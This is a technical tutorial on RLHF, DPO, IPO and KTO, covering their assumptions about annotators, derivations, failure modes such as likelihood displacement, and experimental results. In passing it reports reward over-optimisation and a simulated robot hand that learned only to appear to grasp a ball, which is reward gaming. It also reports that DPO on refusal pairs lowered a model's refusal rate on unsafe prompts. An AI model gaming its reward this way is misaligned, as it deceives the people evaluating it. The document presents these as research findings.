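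The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They distinguished less clearly between the proposed rule and growth in proportion to ln M, which fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, but not PPO. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human annotators, so neither study measured the gap between what people choose and what they want.

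### What RLHF assumes about annotators

Sun and colleagues give conditions under which the Bradley-Terry formula describes annotators' choices exactly. The formula holds if each response has a fixed worth, annotators perceive that worth with some personal error, and they choose the response that seems better to them. The difference between an annotator's two errors must also follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. RLHF therefore relies on several assumptions, which enter at different points in the mathematics.

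The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the response but not on the annotator, so if some annotators want brevity and others want detail, the reward model has to average over them. Using a single scale also fixes how preferences combine. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds multiply to (7/3)², or about 5.4, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 84% will prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60%, no set of rewards can fit all three percentages.

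*Annotators' choices are noisy readings of a response's worth.* The logistic function in the loss represents this noise, which gives reward differences a definite size. If everyone always chose the better response, the loss would keep falling as the gap between scores grew, and no finite gap would be best. A pair with only one vote looks unanimous, so the reward model has to learn from similar pairs how much annotators would disagree about it. The formula also doesn't account for mistakes that annotators share. If most of them overrate confident answers, the reward model will treat confidence as part of an answer's worth.

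*The noise depends only on the difference in reward.* The loss applies the same curve to every pair, so it treats an even vote as evidence that two responses are equally good. But votes can also be even because the responses are hard to compare, like two long proofs with an error in one of them. Suppose the true gap is 2, which would normally produce 88% of votes for the better response, but judgements of this kind of pair are twice as noisy. The share falls to σ(2/2), or about 73%, and the reward model learns a gap of 1. Since beta is the same for every prompt, the policy has half as much incentive to improve on prompts where responses are this hard to judge.

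The inferred reward gaps also depend on the shape of the curve. If annotators' errors follow a normal distribution, the curve is that of a different model, proposed by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. A 99% vote implies a reward gap 5.4 times as large as a 70% vote does in the Bradley-Terry model, but 4.4 times as large in Thurstone's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model, which reduces to it only under particular assumptions about how scores are distributed.

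Adding up the losses for separate pairs assumes that the judgements are independent, because it is the same as multiplying their probabilities. InstructGPT's annotators judged responses to roughly 800 prompts each on average. One person's habits could therefore affect hundreds of pairs, and each pair would count as separate evidence in the loss. To see how much this mattered, Ouyang and colleagues split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. Accuracy on the group left out was 69.6%, about three points lower than on the groups used for training. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore shared across annotators, but OpenAI had selected all of them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

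*Annotators can see what matters.* Developers make this assumption when they put r into the training objective as if it measured what they want. The loss used to fit r doesn't require it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) similarly separates the question of which reward a dataset teaches from the question of whether that reward is a good one to pursue. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand from early work on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Even if the annotators' choices had fitted the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, the reward would still have been wrong. More comparisons of the same kind would only have made the reward model better at predicting the annotators' mistaken judgments.

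### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes no set of rewards can put responses in the order that annotators prefer. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that preferences can form a cycle when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose the sleep question has a third answer, C, and 70% of annotators prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85, but the three gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts an even split for each pair instead of the 70% preference that annotators expressed.

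Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. If one annotator ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, handles cycles by replacing the single reward with the probability that annotators prefer one response to another. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. Two players who both use such a policy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In the example, a policy that always gave A would lose 70% of comparisons to one that always gave C. A policy that gave each answer a third of the time would win exactly half its comparisons against any other policy.

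This solves the mathematical problem but leaves some practical ones. Users who ask the same question would get different kinds of answer by chance. The method also relies on predicted preferences between responses that nobody has compared, and those predictions can be wrong. And a policy can win most of its comparisons even if annotators overlook something important.

### Whether getting the order right is enough

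Sun and colleagues have a good reply to many of these objections. They argue that a reward model doesn't have to satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumptions, because it only needs to put responses in the right order. If three responses are worth 1, 2 and 3, a reward model that scores them 10, 11 and 50 will still pick the best. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win, and using its output as the score. They compared these classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, and report that the classifiers were effective.

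The reply works for best-of-n sampling, where only the order of the scores affects the choice. It works less well for PPO, which trains the policy to raise its average score. Suppose three responses are worth 0, 1 and 3. A policy that gives the first and third equally often averages 1.5, which is better than always giving the second. A reward model might put the responses in the right order but score them 0, 1 and 1.2. The first policy would then average only 0.6 and the second would average 1, so training would favour the worse policy. The penalty's effect also depends on the size of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta, so a developer can correct for it by doubling beta, but no single beta can correct scores that are stretched unevenly.

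Comparisons can also produce the wrong order. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot control policies, describes one policy that scores 1 on 70% of attempts and 0 on the rest, and another that always scores 0.85. The second has the higher average, but the first wins 70% of their comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts it on top. More data only increases confidence in the wrong ranking, because each comparison records which policy won but not by how much. *AnyRank* recommends measuring performance directly where possible, but developers turn to annotators mostly when they can't do this.

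A reward model can order most responses correctly and still be wrong about the ones it scores highest. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model gave each response a single score and always chose the higher-scoring of two, so its choices contained no cycles, disagreements or careless judgements. Training against proxies fitted to these choices still led to over-optimisation. A reward model can be useful for choosing among a few responses like those it was trained on, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. But as training moves the policy further from those responses, accuracy on ordinary pairs becomes weaker evidence that the scores can be trusted.

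## DPO: training on preference pairs without a reward model

The exact solution to RLHF's objective contains a sum over every possible response, so developers can't use it directly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The sum is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

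### Deriving the loss

Take a single prompt, and write π(y) for the policy's probability of response y and π₀(y) for the reference model's. RLHF maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

This formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose the only two possible responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The best policy then gives the first response 88% of the time if β is 0.5, but only 62% of the time if β is 2.

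Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof that no policy does better. They rewrite the objective as

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ best policy)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π is the best policy. Computing Z is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens.

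The next step is to take logarithms of the formula for the best policy and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(A) − r(B) = β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B))

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference. Putting it into the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model gives the DPO loss for a pair in which an annotator preferred y₁ to y₂:

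loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β ln(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

A developer can now compute every term from the two models. Reinforcement learning is unnecessary because every policy is already the best policy for its own implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the implicit reward can express any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards for a prompt turns them into implicit rewards without changing the predicted choices or the best policy.

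### The loss and gradient for one pair

In the earlier sleep question, A is the short answer and B is the long plan. As in the PPO example, A has a log-probability of −45 under the reference model and −40 under the policy, so its log ratio is 5. If B has a log-probability of −300 under the reference model and −302 under the policy, its log ratio is −2. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.5 for A and −0.2 for B, a gap of 0.7.

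If an annotator preferred A, the loss is −ln σ(0.7) ≈ 0.40. If the annotator preferred B, it is −ln σ(−0.7) ≈ 1.10. The half-trained reward model in the previous section had the same losses because its scores for A and B also differed by 0.7. The loss depends only on how much each response's log-probability has changed from the reference model, so the long plan isn't penalized for its much lower log-probability.

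Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to

β · σ(implicit reward of rejected response − implicit reward of preferred response)

If the vote is for A, this is 0.1 × σ(−0.7) ≈ 0.033. The second factor, the gradient weight, is about 0.33 here. It starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy and the reference model start out identical. It rises to 0.95 if the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a gap of 3, and falls to 0.05 if it ranks the pair correctly by the same gap. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

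DPO needs only two models, the policy and the reference model, while PPO needs four. The policy doesn't generate any text during DPO training. Ideally, the reference model is the one that wrote the responses. If developers using a public dataset don't have that model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference model by SFT on the preferred responses.

### The original experiments in 2023

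Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with other methods on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, a model had to write a positive continuation of a film review's opening. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gained more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since both methods have the same objective, the difference must come from how well each one optimises it.

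The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using human preferences from earlier research. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. PPO's results got much worse at high temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

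For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only method with practical compute requirements that produced responses GPT-4 preferred to the ones annotators had chosen. It did about as well as best-of-n sampling with 128 responses. These results are weak evidence about PPO, because the only PPO-trained model the researchers tested did no better than the base Pythia model, and they used best-of-n sampling as a rough substitute.

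The choice of judge mattered too. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise, but only 47% of the time when the prompt didn't mention concision. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because it matched people's judgements more closely. The experiments showed that DPO could compete with PPO on small models with much less effort, but its lead was only a few points and depended on the judge's prompt, so they didn't settle which method is better. Other groups have since compared the two, and their results are relevant to the later discussion of which method to choose.

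### When DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy

The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, but only under certain conditions. The first, assumed by Rafailov and colleagues, is that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the equivalence holds without this assumption, as long as some set of finite rewards fits the choices best. For example, if annotators' preferences form a cycle, both methods fit the same inadequate rewards and reach the same policy. If the Bradley-Terry model fails, that is therefore a problem for both methods and doesn't favor either.

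The second condition is that the pairs cover the relevant responses. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and annotators compare only the first two. If their votes imply that the first should be twice as likely as the second, DPO's loss is equally low whether the policy's probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 or 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a similar example to show that a loss of this kind can have infinitely many solutions. In RLHF, the policy would sometimes give the third response during training, and the reward model would score it. The KL penalty would also discourage the policy from giving it 97% of the time.

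Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs need data that covers the responses of every policy training could produce, whereas PPO needs data that covers only those of the best policy. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces the KL limit only once training reaches the optimum. As one remedy, they describe adding a KL penalty measured on fresh responses from the policy, which brings back some of the sampling that DPO was meant to avoid.

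### A policy that can't represent the optimum

The third condition is that the language model can represent the best policy. The formula for that policy sets each response's probability separately, but a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO go wrong even with unlimited data from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

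An estimator is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the process that produced the data. When DPO is misspecified, it fits the implicit rewards that match the data best overall, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for the responses are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so all three are equally likely at the starting point, θ = 0. Making the first response more likely always makes the second less likely.

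Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Annotators prefer the first 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. To match this with beta at 1, DPO sets θ to 1, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response, the second, is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, because the reward model would score the second response above the first. DPO would also have lowered θ if most comparisons had been between the first two responses.

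This example satisfies the coverage condition, since the reference model gives every response a probability of one third, so coverage alone does not rule out the problem. But the example is extreme, and it does not prove that the problem is common. A real language model has billions of parameters and can adjust many responses nearly independently.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training response, so the model can fit the annotations without distorting the policy. A penalty discourages combinations of these numbers that would change the policy RLHF reaches. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. The result fits their theory but doesn't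 confirm it, since the extra numbers could also have helped by offsetting mistaken labels. Their main comparisons also leave out RLHF, the method AuxDPO is supposed to approximate.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO when the policy, the reward model or both are limited. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum. Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy during training, doesn't always close the gap. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because RLHF trains the policy on a distorted reward that DPO never uses. InstructGPT could have been such a case, since its reward model was much smaller than its largest policy. When the policy and reward model are limited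 in the same way, RLHF and DPO do equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

RLHF can also have an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while the error of a reward model fitted to use only a few features can shrink roughly as k ln d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the second quantity is about a fourteenth of the first, ignoring constants. The task was chosen to show this difference, so the ratio isn't a prediction for real preference data. The result suggests why a separate reward model can be worth training, even though DPO can in principle learn the same preferences.

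### Unanimous labels and IPO

When every annotator prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. In the formula for the best policy, an infinite gap gives B a probability of zero whatever beta is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the KL restraint weakens as preferences become more one-sided.

Recorded preferences are often unanimous even when annotators' real preferences aren't. If 80% of annotators would prefer A, three annotators chosen at random will all choose A about 51% of the time. If each pair has only one annotator and each response appears in only one pair, half of the responses never win a comparison.

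A larger beta makes the policy move less for a given implicit reward gap, but the loss still keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss for RLHF's reward model does the same, but in practice developers regularise the model, which keeps the gap finite. If the reward model's gap is 3 and beta is 0.1, the best policy's log ratios differ by 30. DPO has no separate reward-training stage in which to limit the gap.

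Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on problems with three possible responses. In one problem, the data ranked the first response above the second and the second above the third. The policy trained with DPO ended up always giving the first response, however strong the restraint was. These tests let the probability of each response vary freely, and training lasted 18,000 steps. Language models share parameters between prompts and usually train for much less time, so developers may stop before the gap becomes extreme. The stopping time then controls how far the policy moves, along with beta.

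This failure can look like success in the training logs, because the loss on the training pairs approaches zero, the policy ranks almost all of them correctly, and the implicit reward gap keeps growing. The warning signs are that the loss on held-out pairs stops falling or starts to rise, and that responses sampled from the policy show a growing KL divergence from the reference model.

The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO). When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that a response will be preferred, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds grow without limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.3% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO maximises the probability itself, which can't exceed one. For a single pair, its loss is proportional to

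(h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h is the preferred response's log ratio minus the rejected one's, and τ plays the same role as beta. In the sleep example, h is 5 − (−2) = 7. When τ is 0.1, the target for h is 5, so IPO would reduce h, whereas DPO with a beta of 0.1 would still increase it.

When the reference model gives the only two possible responses equal probability and annotators always prefer the first, IPO's best policy gives the first a probability of σ(1/(2τ)). This is about 62% with τ at 1 and 99% with τ at 0.1, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended. However, IPO gives every recorded preference the same target, whether the annotator saw a large difference or a tiny one. The original paper tested IPO only on small problems like this. In the later experiment by Gopalan and colleagues, the model trained with IPO on UltraFeedback answered 31.7% of the MMLU-Pro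 questions correctly, which was better than DPO but well behind AuxDPO.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose that training lowers the log probability of A, the preferred response, from −45 to −50 and that of B from −300 to −330. With beta at 0.1, the implicit reward gap is 2.5 and the loss is only 0.08, yet the policy is about 148 times less likely to produce A. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

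It appears to be common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compares log-probabilities on test data before and after DPO and finds that they fall sharply for both preferred and rejected responses. Some decline is consistent with the theory, because in the formula for the best policy, a response becomes more likely only if its reward is higher than β ln Z. Two responses that are both worse than the model's usual output should therefore both become rarer. Whether the decline matters depends on which responses become more likely instead.

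Razin and colleagues studied this by training each model on a single prompt that required a one-word answer, with one word marked as preferred and another as rejected. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes".

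This happens because of how a language model represents words. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have related vectors. Training on the pair shifts the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. As a simplified example, put the words on a line, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Subtracting the rejected "Never" from the preferred "No" gives +0.5, which points towards "Yes". Each word's score changes by its position times 0.5, so "Yes" gains 0.5, "No" loses 0.5 and "Never" loses 0.75. "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" is the only one of the three words whose score has increased.

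For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with similarity scores that differed between groups. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this effect.

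Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The model was already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, its refusal rate on the training prompts still fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering the pairs increased refusals more. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training, since DPO often improves how well models follow instructions.

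DPO-positive, a variant by Pal and colleagues, addresses the problem by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the policy gives the preferred response a lower probability than the reference model does. In the UltraFeedback experiment by Gopalan and colleagues, the model trained with DPO-positive scored 32.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.1% for DPO. Other objectives, proposed in the same paper as CLAIR, control the direction in which each response's probability moves. IPO does not solve the problem, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the log ratios, and Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with it.

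A developer can't detect displacement from the loss, the ranking accuracy or the implicit reward gap, because all three may be improving while it happens. The developer needs to log the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses separately. If those of the preferred responses fall, the next step is to sample from the policy and read the samples to see what has replaced the preferred responses.

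### What DPO assumes about annotators

DPO keeps RLHF's Bradley-Terry loss and its assumptions about annotators, including that they share the same preferences. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* points out that this assumption can bias the model towards the majority's preferences.

DPO also depends more heavily on which comparisons annotators make. Without a reward model to score other responses, the annotations directly affect only the probabilities of responses in the dataset. The probabilities of other responses change because they depend on the same parameters. The developer therefore assumes that judgements of the pairs in the dataset are enough to determine how the model should behave elsewhere. When the policy can't represent the optimum, how often annotators compare each pair also matters. In the example with three responses, a different mix of comparisons reversed the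 direction of training even though the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

DPO also needs data that reflects annotators' uncertainty. Conflicting choices on similar pairs can limit how far the policy moves, but without them, DPO treats a slight preference as a certain one.

Using a preference as a training signal assumes that training on the difference between the two responses moves the model towards what the annotator wanted. An annotator who picks the clearer of two refusals wants the model to refuse clearly. Training on that pair can still make the model more likely to comply with the request, even though the label is correct and the Bradley-Terry model may describe the choice perfectly.

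## KTO: training on single responses marked good or bad

RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons between responses, so they can't use a user's thumbs-up on a single response. KTO can use this label because it compares the response with a reference point, an idea borrowed from prospect theory.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people often don't choose the gamble with the highest average payoff. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a follow-up to KTO, gives the example of a gamble with an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. Its average payoff is $60, but most people would accept far less than $60 to avoid playing.

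Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, write the value of an outcome z, measured from a reference point such as what a person has now, as

v(z) = z^α for gains

v(z) = −λ(−z)^α for losses

When α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). When λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion).

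Tversky and Kahneman estimated both numbers by having 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts of money. The median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these values, gaining $200 is worth about 1.84 times as much as gaining $100, and losing $100 weighs 2.25 times as much as gaining it. The gamble in the example is then worth about as much as a sure $30, half its average payoff.

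That calculation leaves out the theory's claim that people also misjudge probabilities, and so does KTO, which uses only the value curve. The median estimates imply that people treat a 5% chance of a gain like a 13% chance, and a 90% chance like about a 71% chance.

### The KTO loss

In place of dollars, KTO uses a response's log ratio. Write z₀ for the reference point and

u = β(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − z₀)

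for the response's distance from it. The loss is

λ_D(1 − σ(u)) if the label is desirable

λ_U(1 − σ(−u)) if the label is undesirable

The developer chooses the weights λ_D and λ_U, which are both 1 by default. Suppose one user approves of A, the short answer to the sleep question, whose log ratio is 5 as in the DPO example. With beta at 0.1 and the reference point at 1, u is 0.4 and the loss is 1 − σ(0.4) ≈ 0.40. Another user disapproves of B, the long plan, whose log ratio is −2, so u is −0.3 and the loss is 1 − σ(0.3) ≈ 0.43. Training lowers these losses by making A more likely and B less likely, and neither user needs to have seen the other response.

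The logistic curve preserves diminishing sensitivity, since it is steepest at the reference point and flattens in both directions. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's curve, it levels off completely. In KTO, beta controls how quickly the curve levels off as well as how strongly the policy is held to the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a beta of 0.1 for most cases, and up to 0.5 when the reference model is already very good.

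KTO departs further from prospect theory in how it applies loss aversion. In prospect theory, λ applies to outcomes below the reference point, whereas in KTO the weight depends on the response's label. A desirable response therefore keeps the weight λ_D even while the policy places it below the reference point. The two schemes match only if training moves every desirable response above the reference point and every undesirable one below it.

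Judging each response separately also makes likelihood displacement easier to see. In the earlier example, DPO's loss fell even though the log-probability of A dropped from −45 to −50. If z₀ is zero and A is labeled desirable, the same drop raises KTO's loss from 0.5 to 0.62. A learning rate that is too high can still cause displacement by lowering the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses together.

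### Estimating the reference point

The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so a response counts as a gain only if its log ratio is above the average for the policy's own responses. Suppose the desirable responses in a dataset all open with a greeting. Training could make these responses more likely by teaching the policy to open every answer with a greeting, but this would also raise the reference point. To reduce the loss further, the policy has to learn what else distinguishes the desirable responses.

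Measuring the KL divergence properly requires sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in each small batch, pairing each with the wrong prompt. In a batch of three, the training program pairs the first prompt with the second response, the second with the third, and the third with the first. If the log ratios of these mismatched pairs are 2, −0.5 and 1.5, the estimated reference point is their average, 1. If the average is negative, the program uses zero, because a KL divergence can't be negative. It treats the result as a constant when computing the gradient.

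This estimate is biased, since a recipe isn't a typical answer to a question about sleep. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid using the correctly matched responses because people often chose them as especially good or bad examples, which gives them extreme log ratios. They also argue that an annotator's reference point would be biased towards responses the annotator had recently judged. The comparison between annotator and training batch is loose, since a batch contains whatever examples the program drew.

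If SFT has already used the responses that KTO treats as desirable, the estimate quickly approaches zero, so a developer can fix it at zero and avoid the extra computation.

### Easy, neutral and contradictory examples

A KTO example changes the log-probability of its response in proportion to

β · λ · σ(u)(1 − σ(u))

where λ is the weight for the example's label. The table compares the last part of this expression, for a desirable response, with DPO's gradient weight for a pair whose implicit rewards differ by the same amount.

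| Example | Value of u, or DPO's reward gap | KTO's factor | DPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: the policy already agrees with the label | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Contradictory: the policy strongly disagrees | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

Easy examples have little effect on training with either DPO or KTO. The examples that the policy gets most wrong have the most effect in DPO but little in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's effect on KTO training approaches zero as u tends to positive or negative infinity, provided that the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded.

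The researchers see this as protection against wrong labels. If thousands of users approve of clear answers and one user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on gibberish, training on the other labels will make gibberish less likely, and the mistaken label will lose its influence. But KTO can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that is hard to learn. A user might approve of an unusual but correct proof to which the policy assigns a very low probability. The loss would treat this label the same way as the accidental click.

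The protection is also absent at the start of training. The policy and the reference model are then identical, so u is zero for every example and a mislabelled response has as much influence as any other. It loses that influence only if other examples move the policy in the opposite direction. If many annotators make the same mistake, the other examples may never move the policy far enough.

Long responses reach the flat part of the curve sooner. With beta at 0.1, u falls to −5 when a response's log ratio is 50 below the reference point. For a 300-token response, an average drop of about 0.17 per token is enough. To reduce the risk of ignoring useful examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data. With beta at 0.01, the same response would have a u of −0.5 and a factor of 0.235, almost as high as a neutral example's. A mislabelled response with the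 same log ratio would also regain its influence.

### Why a bounded loss tolerates random mistakes

Another property of the loss helps with wrong labels. When both weights are 1, the loss for calling a response desirable and the loss for calling it undesirable always add up to 1. If L is the average loss with correct labels and a random fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the expected loss becomes

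(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + ε

If 20% of labels are wrong, the expected loss is 0.6L + 0.2, where L is the loss on correct labels. The policy with the lowest loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest expected loss on the flawed ones. DPO's loss lacks this property because its losses for the two possible labels of a pair don't have a constant sum. They add up to 1.39 when the implicit rewards are equal and to 5.01 when the rewards differ by 5, so wrong labels discourage large gaps between the rewards.

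Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for preference pairs in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their proof also covers one-sided mistakes, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses regardless of quality. Swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its label, so the researchers can treat one-sided mistakes as if they were evenly distributed.

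Single labels can't be swapped in this way. Suppose annotators reject 30% of good responses and approve 10% of bad ones. By the same calculation, these errors multiply the loss on good responses by 0.4 and the loss on bad responses by 0.8, so good responses have half as much influence as they should. A developer who knew the error rates could correct for this with λ_D and λ_U, but those rates can't be worked out from the labels alone.

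### Weighting unequal numbers of labels

The weights mostly serve to balance the two kinds of label. If n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it generally works best to keep

(λ_D · n_D) / (λ_U · n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, a developer could leave λ_U at 1 and set λ_D between 10 and 15. At 10, the two groups have equal total weight, and at 15 the desirable group has half as much again.

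The best ratio depended on the data. It was about 1.33 in experiments with unbalanced subsets of three other collections of human feedback, and 1 on UltraFeedback. For tasks such as preventing toxic responses, where avoiding bad outputs matters most, the researchers suggest trying a ratio below 1.

These weights also magnify labeling mistakes in the smaller group. If λ_D is 10, one accidental thumbs-up has as much influence as ten correct thumbs-down labels on responses at the same distance from the reference point.

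### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues place KTO in a family they call human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss in this family depends on how far a response's implicit reward is above or below a reference point. A value function converts that difference into perceived value, which must never fall as the implicit reward rises.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that DPO and the clipped objective used in PPO also belong to the family of human-aware loss functions. In DPO, the rejected response's implicit reward serves as the reference point, and the value function is ln σ. This curve flattens as gains grow but keeps falling steeply as losses grow, so DPO continues to learn from pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong.

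*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* attributes part of these methods' advantage over plain imitation to the fact that they are human-aware losses. But that family includes both DPO and KTO, which treat a contradictory example in opposite ways, so membership is weak evidence that a loss reflects how people value text.

### The experiments in 2024

The first experiments used Pythia and Llama models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the target responses from the SFT data. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size, although it was trained only on single labels made by splitting the preference pairs. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion. The two methods did equally well on Pythia models.

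When SFT was skipped, the Llama models trained with DPO gave much longer responses and tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation. KTO kept the average length about the same. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO. By default, all methods used DPO's usual learning rate. KTO works best with a rate two to ten times higher, so if anything, this put KTO at a disadvantage.

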